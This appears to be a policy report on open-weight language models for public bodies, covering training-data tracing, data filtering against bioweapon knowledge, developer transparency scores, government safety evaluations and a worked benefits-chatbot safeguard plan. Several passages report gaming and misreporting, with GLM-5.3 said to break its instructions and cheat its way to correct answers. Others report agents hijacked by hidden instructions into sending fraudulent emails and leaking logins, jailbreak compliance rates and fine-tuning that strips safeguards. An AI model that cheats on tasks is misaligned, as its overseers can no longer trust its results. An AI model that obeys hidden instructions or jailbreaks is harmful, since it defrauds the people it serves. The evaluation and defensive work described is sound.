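### Tracing a reply to training text

Open training data let outsiders work backwards from a text model's reply to the data it was trained on. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of fully open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The tool shows which passages of a reply appear word for word in the model's training data. For OLMo 2 32B, the data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, and the search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply.

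Reading all that text for every reply would take too long, so the developers built an index in advance. It lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find a phrase, the software checks the middle of the list, determines whether the phrase comes earlier or later, and repeats this with the half that remains. Finding one position among 4.6 trillion takes about 42 steps.

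For each point in the reply, the tool finds the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the training data. It then keeps the most distinctive passages. It scores each passage by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, so long passages with rare words get the lowest scores. For a reply of 450 tokens, it keeps 23 passages. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how closely they fit the question and the reply.

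In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool showed web pages containing the same words, often with their addresses, so a reader could judge whether the source was reliable. A council could use such a tool when its benefits chatbot quotes the wrong income limit. If the wording appears on a government page from 2019, the staff have good reason to suspect that the model learned an old rule, and they can give it the current one with each question.

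A match doesn't prove that the document caused the reply or that the statement is true, and Liu and colleagues warn against both conclusions. The model may have learned the same fact from thousands of other pages that word it differently, and the training data contain many false statements. The matched documents are also not always relevant. In an early trial, a human expert rated relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the top-ranked document an average of 1.9 and the top five an average of 1.4.

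The lack of a match proves even less, because a model can copy an idea and change the words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on code with renamed variables, where each new name breaks up a passage that would otherwise match. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 tokens it fell behind by 30 to 45 points in mean reciprocal rank. This measure gives full marks when the true source comes first in the results, half marks when it comes second, and so on.

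Any developer that has kept its full training data could offer a similar tool. Outsiders can build one only if they can get the data, as they can with the Swiss model Apertus. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, made Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. According to their 2025 technical report, they published the weights, the training code, snapshots from during training, and the scripts that prepare the data from openly available sources. They also left out websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, even if the request came after the pages had been collected, and filtered out some personal information. Website owners can check how such requests are applied by reading the published scripts.

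### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Researchers can show that a set of documents causes a behaviour by training one model with the documents and another without them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* to test whether a developer can make a model safer by choosing its training data. They wanted a model that had little knowledge of biological weapons and was hard to teach about them.

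The usual safeguards come after the main training, when the developer teaches a finished model to refuse or tries to suppress what it knows. Attackers with the weights can undo this with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data beforehand instead:

1. They had a language model compile a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology.
2. A program looked for these terms in every training document. It passed about 92% of them without further checks because they contained fewer than two of the terms.
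3. A small classifier could then read the remaining 8% and reject the ones it judged dangerous, so that ordinary biology stayed in.

The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, and the filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, and used unfiltered data for one of them. For the main part of the filtered models' training, they removed every document with two or more of the terms, without checking it with the classifier. In the final phase, they restored some of the harmless documents for one of the filtered models.

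All the models then answered questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Many of the original questions were too easy to guess. The longest answer was correct 46% of the time, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer without reading them. On the hardest version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

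The filtered models also withstood an attack in which the researchers fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text over 10,000 steps. The best of the safeguards added later failed more than ten times sooner. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, uses further training to scramble a model's internal activity on a dangerous topic. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text, while the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge. A public body that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents would therefore be less likely to remove the safeguard by accident.

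However, a filtered model can still use dangerous facts if someone puts them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when each question came with the paper's summary. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods work better together, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model's help. Filtering training data also doesn't protect the documents that a council feeds into its own system, because a model that never saw a medical record in training can still repeat one from a letter it is summarising.

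These were fairly small models, and the researchers stopped training them while they were still much less capable than other models of their size. Multiple-choice questions measure knowledge of facts, which is only part of what a person would need to build a weapon. The experiment shows convincingly that removing documents from the training data can remove knowledge from a model, but it is weaker evidence of how filtering would work in the largest models.

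### Filters that worked less well

Evidence from larger models is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite research that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They can't say exactly why it failed there but worked in the smaller models, because developers' documents often leave out how much data they filtered and how much computing power they used to do it. Other studies in their review suggest that filters work when they remove a whole field of science. Filters have done little to prevent simpler behaviors such as toxic language, or to remove knowledge of very narrow scientific topics.

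Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. The Decoder had earlier reported that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading models in an independent British test of cyber skills. So even after the removal, the new model was much better at hacking than the old one, probably because general improvements in programming also make a model better at breaking into programs.

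A town hall that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro can measure these skills on its own copy, but it can't learn from the weights what Moonshot removed from the training data, or whether that included advice on defending a network. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering harmful content, but none gives precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result. O'Brien and colleagues released their own code, data and models, so another team can look for documents that their filter missed or removed by mistake.

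### How much open-weight developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they tell the public. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company states the size of its training data or has a process for reporting flaws. Twenty of the indicators concern data. Seven companies submitted reports on their main model, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time before discussing their differences. The companies could then challenge their scores.

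The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though part of the fall may be due to stricter indicators. Five of the companies had released the weights of their main model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) give some of the individual scores. In the table, "sources of data" covers 12 indicators on where the data came from, and "contents of data" covers five on the data's size, languages, subjects and availability.

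| Open-weight developer and model | Total score | Sources of data | Contents of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 92% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 17% | 20% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 17% | 20% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 41 | 31% | 15% |

The five open-weight developers averaged 50, and the eight closed ones about 35. Most of the gap is due to IBM, without which the open-weight average falls to 39. Writer, which sells a closed model to businesses, was among the top three. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were all in the lower half, though their open models are far more widely known than IBM's. Those three companies scored 20% for disclosing the contents of their data, which they earned by stating how much data they had used.

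Of the 13 companies, only IBM gave outsiders access to its training data, and only IBM released the code to train its model. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A council that compares published benchmark scores therefore can't make the correction in the housing law example for any of these models, open or closed.

The index leaves out universities and non-profits, so it doesn't cover OLMo or Apertus. It also describes models that were current in May 2025, and company policies may have changed since. Still, Wan and colleagues have found in three editions that open-weight developers disclose more on average, but that a buyer can't infer from published weights that a company has been open about anything else.

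### Reasons to keep the data back

Publishing a dataset can both harm and help the people whose information it contains. A name on a forgotten web page becomes easier to find once it is in a searchable collection, and nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could expose personal details and copyrighted text. But publication also allowed Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, to go through LAION-5B and report 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children. LAION confirmed only some of them but removed every link that matched. If the dataset had been secret, the links would probably have stayed in it, and the children's families would have had no one to complain to.

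Copyright gives developers a more self-interested reason for secrecy. Wan and colleagues note that lawsuits over training data discourage companies from revealing what they used, and that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A published list of sources would give authors the evidence they need to sue. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose its data and stay in business. Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that secrecy is largely a choice, but the choice may be harder for a company that trained on pirated books, which has much more to lose from disclosure than one that didn't. Still, secrecy for this reason protects the developer by harming authors, and a public body has no obvious interest in helping with that.

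The safety argument for withholding data is strongest for small, concentrated collections. A full list of the documents that a biology filter removed would give anyone a ready-made training set for restoring that knowledge to a model. O'Brien's team used a collection of this kind to attack its own models, and the collection's owners share it only with people who register. This is a good reason to restrict the rejected documents, but not to hide the filter's general rules, its error rate or the billions of ordinary pages that passed.

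A developer can also allow checks without publishing everything. It can give researchers conditional access to the data, as LAION does for Re-LAION-5B, or compare image fingerprints against a list without showing anyone the images. It could also run a search service that reports whether a given passage is in the data. A council could then submit its 1,000 test questions, or a sentence from a leaked confidential report, and learn whether the model was trained on them. The council would have to trust that the developer had searched all the data it used, whereas with a fully open model it could run the search itself.

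## Who inspects open models, and what have they found?

Publishing a model lets outsiders inspect it, but someone still has to decide the work is worth doing. Governments, universities, security firms and companies that use open models have all done some of this work. Since 2025, government testers have concentrated on a few well-known models, and increasingly on how well those models can hack. Government testers could have found almost everything they have reported by using a hosted service, even if the weights had not been published.

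### What each inspector has reason to look for

The US government's inspector is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now renamed, which is part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its duties. They include testing "adversary" systems for foreign influence and for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a secret signal, and working for US dominance of international standards. The centre therefore has good reason to examine Chinese models, and the US government has an interest in the result. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Outsiders who suspect bias can rerun the public tests on the same weights, but not CAISI's private ones.

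University researchers study questions that interest them, such as racial bias in court decisions, and also write many of the tests that governments use. Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the leading ones.

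Security firms look for the risks that worry their customers. In 2026, one such firm, Irregular, tested how well two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, could carry out long attacks.

Deployers know their own task best but have little reason to publish what they learn. For an investigation into Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second congressional committee requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees also reviewed internal evaluation records. A council would learn more from another council's test on housing letters than from any test of hacking, but only if the other council published it.

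### From DeepSeek to Kimi

CAISI's first evaluation, in September 2025, covered DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares them on 19 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. In software engineering and hacking, the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights, not through the company's service.

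The security results matter more to a public body. An agent is a model that can act as well as write, for example by sending emails. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading US models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and passed on login details. CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a forbidden request so that the model complies. With the jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the US models answered 8%.

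DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the US models. CAISI looked at this again in November 2025 with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and reported that its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A city that tested a chatbot built on this model only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

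CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no such test. That August, Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to the Commerce Department that results on manipulated outputs were "no longer being published". An inspector can stop testing for something without anyone else starting to, even when the weights remain available.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was much harder to hijack than the DeepSeek results might suggest. CAISI placed attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the best of 31 public attacks for each kind of scenario, and none succeeded. When a program kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones.

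GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how the tester described the task. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve the same skills but state no malicious purpose.

In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The leading models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

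The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. A full attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed one attempt in ten, whereas the two most reliable closed models completed six and seven in ten. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so these success rates apply to an easy target.

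Japan's AI Safety Institute found that a later model, GLM-5.3, was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular tested the same model and found that it carried out some multistage attacks successfully but in some cases broke its instructions, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. The failure to follow instructions matters to anyone who wants to use the model, including people who aren't worried about hacking.

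In December the UK institute reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model to which Anthropic restricts access, on a new set of simulated networks. According to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026), each successful attack cost about $42 to run, and the testers did not have to jailbreak or modify the model.

Hacking scores are mainly evidence about the risk of releasing a model. The hijacking tests come closest to measuring the risk of deploying one, since an agent that reads a council's inbox will be reading messages from strangers.

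### How far open models trail closed ones

Governments also use these tests to estimate how many months the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. CAISI gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI chooses the scores that best fit the results of 35 models, then compares a new model's ability score with the trend among the leading US models over time.

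CAISI (2026) used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 800, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each 400-point lead on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag at about eight months.

DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a lag of about two. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, and CAISI keeps the tasks secret so that no developer can train on them. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, they scored 90% and 96%. Some of that contrast may reflect the difficulty of long programming tasks, but CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which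 DeepSeek did badly.

The estimates for hacking are shorter. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that range. The model was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months before it. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a US developer's report that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The December result does not show that the lag has vanished, because that depends on how old Mythos 5 is and whether a newer closed model does better.

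An average lag also hides how much the gap varies between tasks. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 both scored 91% on GPQA-Diamond, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Nobody has published equivalent figures for summarising letters.

### Which findings needed the weights?

The table sorts the main findings by whether an inspector could have made them through a hosted service, meaning one that answers questions and lets the model use tools but does not reveal the model's internals.

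| Finding | Possible through a hosted service? | What the weights added |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 is easy to hijack and jailbreak (NIST) | Yes | A test without any filters the host might add |
| Kimi K2 Thinking favours official Chinese positions more in Chinese than in English (CAISI) | Yes | A way to check that the bias is in the model, not in a host's filter |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind (CAISI) | Yes | Secret questions could stay on the inspector's own servers |
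| GLM-5.2 resists known hijacking attacks but helps to write exploits (CAISI) | Yes | The conditions that a self-hosting body would face |
| Kimi K3 is well behind at hacking (UK AISI / CAISI) | Yes | Nothing that depended on publication, since the results came out first |
| Open-weight models trail by four to seven months at hacking (UK AI Security Institute) | Yes | Easier repetition by others |
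| Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks (Martin) | Yes | Easier repetition by others |
| Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards (Casper and colleagues) | Only if the service allows harmful training | Freedom to train the model on anything |
| A legal model's verdicts shift with dialect when researchers steer its internal activity | No | Access to the activity itself |

The institutes reached their main conclusion about Kimi K3 before the public could download the model. Moonshot offered it as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the institutes reported on 23 July. Because of how the model was hosted, they could run only a small selection of tests, so their finding was less precise than usual.

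The results that governments have published come from black-box tests, even when the testers had the weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented servers, then judged it by its answers and actions. It did not test a version with the safeguards removed, so it calls its misuse results a lower bound. Its report also does not describe a search for backdoors, although this is one of CAISI's duties and the one where access to the weights would help most.

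CAISI ran its own copy of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai's service and other hosts might have given different results, especially on security. This also let CAISI control and check the settings, which can affect scores. Without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, for example, the model's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10%. CAISI first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to make sure it had set the model up correctly.

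Open weights also let inspectors work more independently of developers. To measure the full hacking ability of the closed US models, CAISI used versions with the outer safeguards switched off, which an inspector can get only with the developer's help. A downloaded open-weight model has no such outer safeguards unless the user adds them, so an inspector doesn't need the developer to remove any.

Buying a closed model does not rule out tests like CAISI's if the contract allows them, so one argument for open models is weaker for a public body.

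### Tests that few people run

Tests that depend most on access to the weights are also scarce. Casper and colleagues found that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had published pre-release tests of what the model could do after harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and found that it was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3.

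Later developers have taken other precautions. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Neither step is the same as attacking the model with further training and publishing the result. Yet Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned to disable the safeguards, and the House Homeland Security Committee puts the computing cost of doing so for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars.

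Inspections also cover only a small share of open models. Hugging Face, the largest public repository, held more than two million models in 2025, while CAISI's published evaluations between September 2025 and November 2026 concentrated on eight Chinese models. Most models in the repository are variants of others or have hardly any users, so these figures overstate the gap. But a variant can behave differently from its parent, and the House committee warns that companies adapt and rename Chinese models, so a buyer may not know which evaluation applies.

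Even a council that downloads GLM-5.2 may not run the version that CAISI tested. CAISI used a version that stores each weight in 8 bits, half the size of the original, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. It checked that the compression did not lower the scores much. A council with less hardware might compress the model further, and CAISI's check would not cover that.

Other models are left out for political reasons. CAISI's job is to evaluate American systems and those of adversaries, so it has little reason to examine the Swiss Apertus or the Spanish ALIA, though a European council might well prefer either. None of the evaluations described here tested a model on benefit claims, housing letters or other routine council work.

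### Do many readers find the faults?

The belief that publication leads to scrutiny comes from open-source software. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," arguing that with many readers, any given fault will be obvious to somebody.

The usual counterexample is Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. One computer could check that its connection to another was still alive by sending a short message and asking for it back. The request stated the message's length, but OpenSSL did not check this against the actual length. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, including passwords.

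The faulty code came out in March 2012, and anyone could read it. It stayed in use for two years, until a Google engineer reviewing the code and a Finnish security company testing its own tools independently found the bug. In the days after the announcement in April 2014, someone used the bug to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from the Canada Revenue Agency.

Millions of people used OpenSSL, but very few read its code. Its small team received about $2,000 a year in donations, and companies that depended on it could assume that others had checked it. Heartbleed showed that a project's popularity does not guarantee that enough people will review its code. It does not contradict Raymond's claim, though, since outsiders did find the bug, one of them by reading the code.

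That lesson applies to model weights. A model's download count doesn't show whether anyone has inspected it, and a public body that relies on other people's checks needs to know who made them and when.

Having more testers also helps, but only when the testers differ. If each of 50 teams has an independent 2% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If all 50 run the same benchmark on the same model, they are almost like one team, and the chance stays near 2%. Published work on GLM-5.3 is closer to the second case than it looks, because CAISI, Japan's institute, Irregular and an American developer all examined the model and were all interested in hacking.

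People cannot find flaws in a model by reading its weights the way they find bugs by reading source code. An engineer who looked at OpenSSL's code could point to the missing comparison and add it in a few lines. Programmers can also divide software so that each reads one part, but a thousand volunteers could not inspect a model by each reading a few million of its weights.

A tester with a particular use in mind does for model weights what a reader does for source code. The Finnish company's discovery is the better comparison because it came from sending messages to the software and examining the replies. People can test any language model this way, open or closed, but they will find problems only if they send the right messages.

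## How does a public body turn findings into safeguards?

Published tests of open models mostly cover hacking, general knowledge and refusals, so a public body must decide which findings matter for its own service, look for faults that nobody else has tested for, and choose a safeguard for each problem.

In an invented example, a benefits agency plans to put an assistant on its website to answer questions about entitlements. The assistant will use an open-weight model running on the agency's own servers. The agency expects 10,000 queries a month. About 100 of them will be hazardous, meaning that the user could lose their home or income because of a wrong answer, or is in danger.

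### From a use to a list of failures

The agency starts by writing down what the assistant is for. *10 things we learned running rapid AI experiments* (Love, 2026) describes the one-sentence template that the UK's Department for Business and Trade (DBT) uses for this: given certain data, can we produce a measurable result, so that a stated benefit follows? The agency might write, "Given our published rules, can we correctly answer common questions, so that people can claim without phoning?"

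A public body also needs to write down what the assistant must not do. *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), uses a similar chatbot as a worked example. The chatbot gives information and directs people to the right office but never decides who is eligible, and its designers set this limit at the start.

Next, the agency considers who could be harmed. A claimant could miss an appeal deadline because the assistant quoted an old one. Someone who writes through translation software could get worse advice than others. The assistant could also harm people who never use it, such as a former partner whose address a claimant types in.

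The agency can then list the failures that would cause these harms. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, did this for its own chatbots. GovTech chose three groups of failures: offensive or harmful content, specialist advice that a chatbot is not qualified to give, and political content that could make the civil service look partisan. Goh and colleagues advise splitting a risk into smaller ones only if each part needs a different safeguard.

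The agency can also use other people's findings to add to the list. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 often followed instructions hidden in the material they read, so if claimants can upload letters, the agency should add "follows instructions hidden in a document". Kimi K2 Thinking's political answers varied with the language of the question, which is a reason to add "gives different advice in different languages". The hacking scores don't call for a new entry if the assistant only answers questions.

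### Checking the download

The agency has to download a model before it can test it, and some model files can run harmful code on the computer that opens them. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* recommends several checks:

1. Confirm that the publisher is a real organisation with a track record.
2. Download from the original source and compare each file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the published one. If they differ, discard the file.
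3. Choose the safetensors format where possible. Files in the older "pickle" formats can run hidden code when someone loads them.
4. Scan the files, then run the model for the first time on an isolated machine without real data, working passwords or a connection to internal systems.
5. Record the exact version, and never let the live service fetch whatever version is newest.

A matching checksum shows that the agency has the same file the publisher uploaded. It doesn't test the model's behaviour, so a model with a backdoor in its weights could pass all these checks.

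The agency also needs to know whether it has the original model or somebody's variant. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counts about 2,700 labelled variants of four small models on Hugging Face. The variants it examines include some that people had trained on harmful data or altered so that they no longer refuse. Starting from the original developer's release is safer.

Oxford's checklist tells staff not to proceed if they can't trace where a model came from and what it was trained on. A strict reading of this rule would exclude most popular open-weight models, since Wan and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba disclose little about their training data. Elsewhere, the checklist treats undisclosed data as a risk to consider. An agency that takes this looser reading should at least record what it doesn't know.

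NCSC-IE also recommends that an agency keep a list of approved models and software, and have a replacement ready in case a developer abandons a model. The agency should find out which other companies its suppliers rely on. Supplier contracts should set deadlines for reporting security incidents and limit the use of the agency's data for training.

### Testing on local cases

The agency's benefits advisers now write test questions with correct answers, using real queries where possible. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises testers to include both common questions and those where a mistake would be serious. For the agency, that means testing routine questions about payment dates and rarer ones about appeals against eviction.

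A wrong answer can come from the source documents rather than the model. Love reports that many of DBT's early experiments struggled because the teams couldn't easily tell a model's errors from gaps or outdated information in those documents. If the agency's website still shows last year's income limit, the assistant will repeat it however good the model is. DBT began tidying its source material and found ways to use real data securely in tests.

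Filters need local tests too. In GovInsider's *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*, the data scientist Gabriel Chua says that filters from Western companies are inadequate in Singapore, where people switch between languages and use Singlish, the local form of English. GovTech therefore built its own filter, LionGuard 2, which also covers Chinese, Malay and some Tamil, according to its *What is Responsible AI*. The benefits agency may find similar gaps with dialects, minority languages or text-message spelling.

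If another AI model marks the answers, the agency also has to check that model's marking. Goh and colleagues recommend comparing its verdicts with human ones.

### Matching failures to safeguards

Designing a failure out of a service is often easier than catching it afterwards. DBT's first public AI tool summarises grants, loans and investments for businesses. *Launching DBT's first public-facing AI feature* (Lunsky, Malik and Hearnshaw, 2025) explains that the team left out free-text input, so users choose from preset options and can't enter personal details or ask about unrelated subjects. The benefits agency could do the same for simple questions, but a claimant facing eviction may need to explain a situation that the preset options don't cover.

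The table shows how the agency might match safeguards to failures, and whether each one depends on open weights.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Does it need open weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Preset choices instead of free text | Claimants enter other people's personal details | No |
| Input and output filters | The assistant answers a hazardous query that a person should handle | No |
| Limited permissions | A hidden instruction makes the assistant alter a claim | No |
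| A link to the source in every answer | A claimant relies on an invented or outdated rule | No |
| Human review | A caseworker acts on a wrong summary | No |
| Fixed version | Answers change after an update that the agency didn't choose | No, but it needs a copy of the model or a contract that guarantees the version |
| Live probe on internal activity | The text looks harmless but the model's activity indicates a hazard | Yes, unless the developer provides access |
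| Retraining | The model keeps making the same mistake despite clear instructions | Yes, though some closed providers sell a limited form |

Most of these safeguards work equally well with a closed model. GovTech designed its filtering service, Sentinel, to work with any language model. An open model may need more work at first. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that the people who deploy one often have to find and connect their own filters.

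Limiting what the system can do helps even when nobody has foreseen the exact failure. According to Love, one DBT user ran a bulk search on an AI tool and accidentally triggered thousands of paid searches, but a spending limit stopped them. Similarly, if the benefits assistant can read only public guidance, an attacker who hijacks it can't use it to change a claim.

Live probes are the main safeguard that depends on access to the model's internals. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes that recognise conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 (guessing scores 0.5) on real-world data unlike their training examples. They performed about as well as a medium-sized language model used as a monitor, with a small fraction of the computation. The paper recommends probes as a first check that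 passes suspicious conversations to a more thorough one.

In preliminary tests in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes did better than three commercial models used as monitors. Those models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old, and a current model might do better than the probes. The agency could probably afford a separate monitor for 10,000 queries a month, so the lower cost of a probe matters more to a much busier service.

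### What a filter catches, and what it costs

Suppose the agency adds a filter to send hazardous queries to a benefits adviser, and the filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of harmless queries. Each month, it would catch 90 of the 100 hazardous queries, miss 10, and flag 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

The advisers receive 288 flagged queries, of which 90, or 31%, are hazardous. Reading them at five minutes each takes 24 hours a month. If only 10 queries in 10,000 were hazardous, the same filter would raise about 209 flags, and only 9 would be correct. The agency therefore must estimate how common hazardous queries are before it can judge a filter by its advertised accuracy.

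A second filter with the same accuracy can reduce either the misses or the workload, depending on how the agency combines the two.

| Arrangement | Flags a month | Correct flags | Hazardous queries missed | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 288 | 90 | 10 | 24 hours |
| Advisers read what either filter flags; errors independent | 491 | 99 | 1 | 41 hours |
| Advisers read only what both filters flag; errors independent | 85 | 81 | 19 | 7 hours |
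| Advisers read what either filter flags; both miss the same hazardous queries | 482 | 90 | 10 | 40 hours |

In the last row, the agency pays for 16 more hours of staff time and catches nothing extra. This can easily happen if both filters were trained on similar examples, since both may miss that "they're changing the locks Thursday" is about eviction. A different kind of check is more likely to catch what the first filter misses. The agency could send any message that mentions a date in the next week to an adviser, or put a button on every page that lets claimants ask for a person.

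Advisers can also miss hazards. If they wrongly dismiss one in ten of the real hazards they see, the number missed with the single filter rises from 10 to 19. About two-thirds of that filter's flags are false alarms, so a busy adviser may be tempted to skim them.

The agency can't easily count the hazardous queries its filter misses by reading ordinary queries. If 10 of 9,712 unflagged queries are hazardous, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none. The agency will learn more by sending a few hundred known hazardous queries through the filter and counting how many it catches.

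### Testing the whole system and deciding when to stop

Safeguards can interfere with each other, so the agency has to test them together. Goh and colleagues cite research in which a model became less safe after developers connected it to a document search or slightly changed its instructions. They therefore test the whole application as a user would, by sending messages and judging the replies. For two public-facing chatbots, GovTech used 1,600 basic prompts and made another 33,600 by applying attack templates to them. The tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to deal with them before launch.

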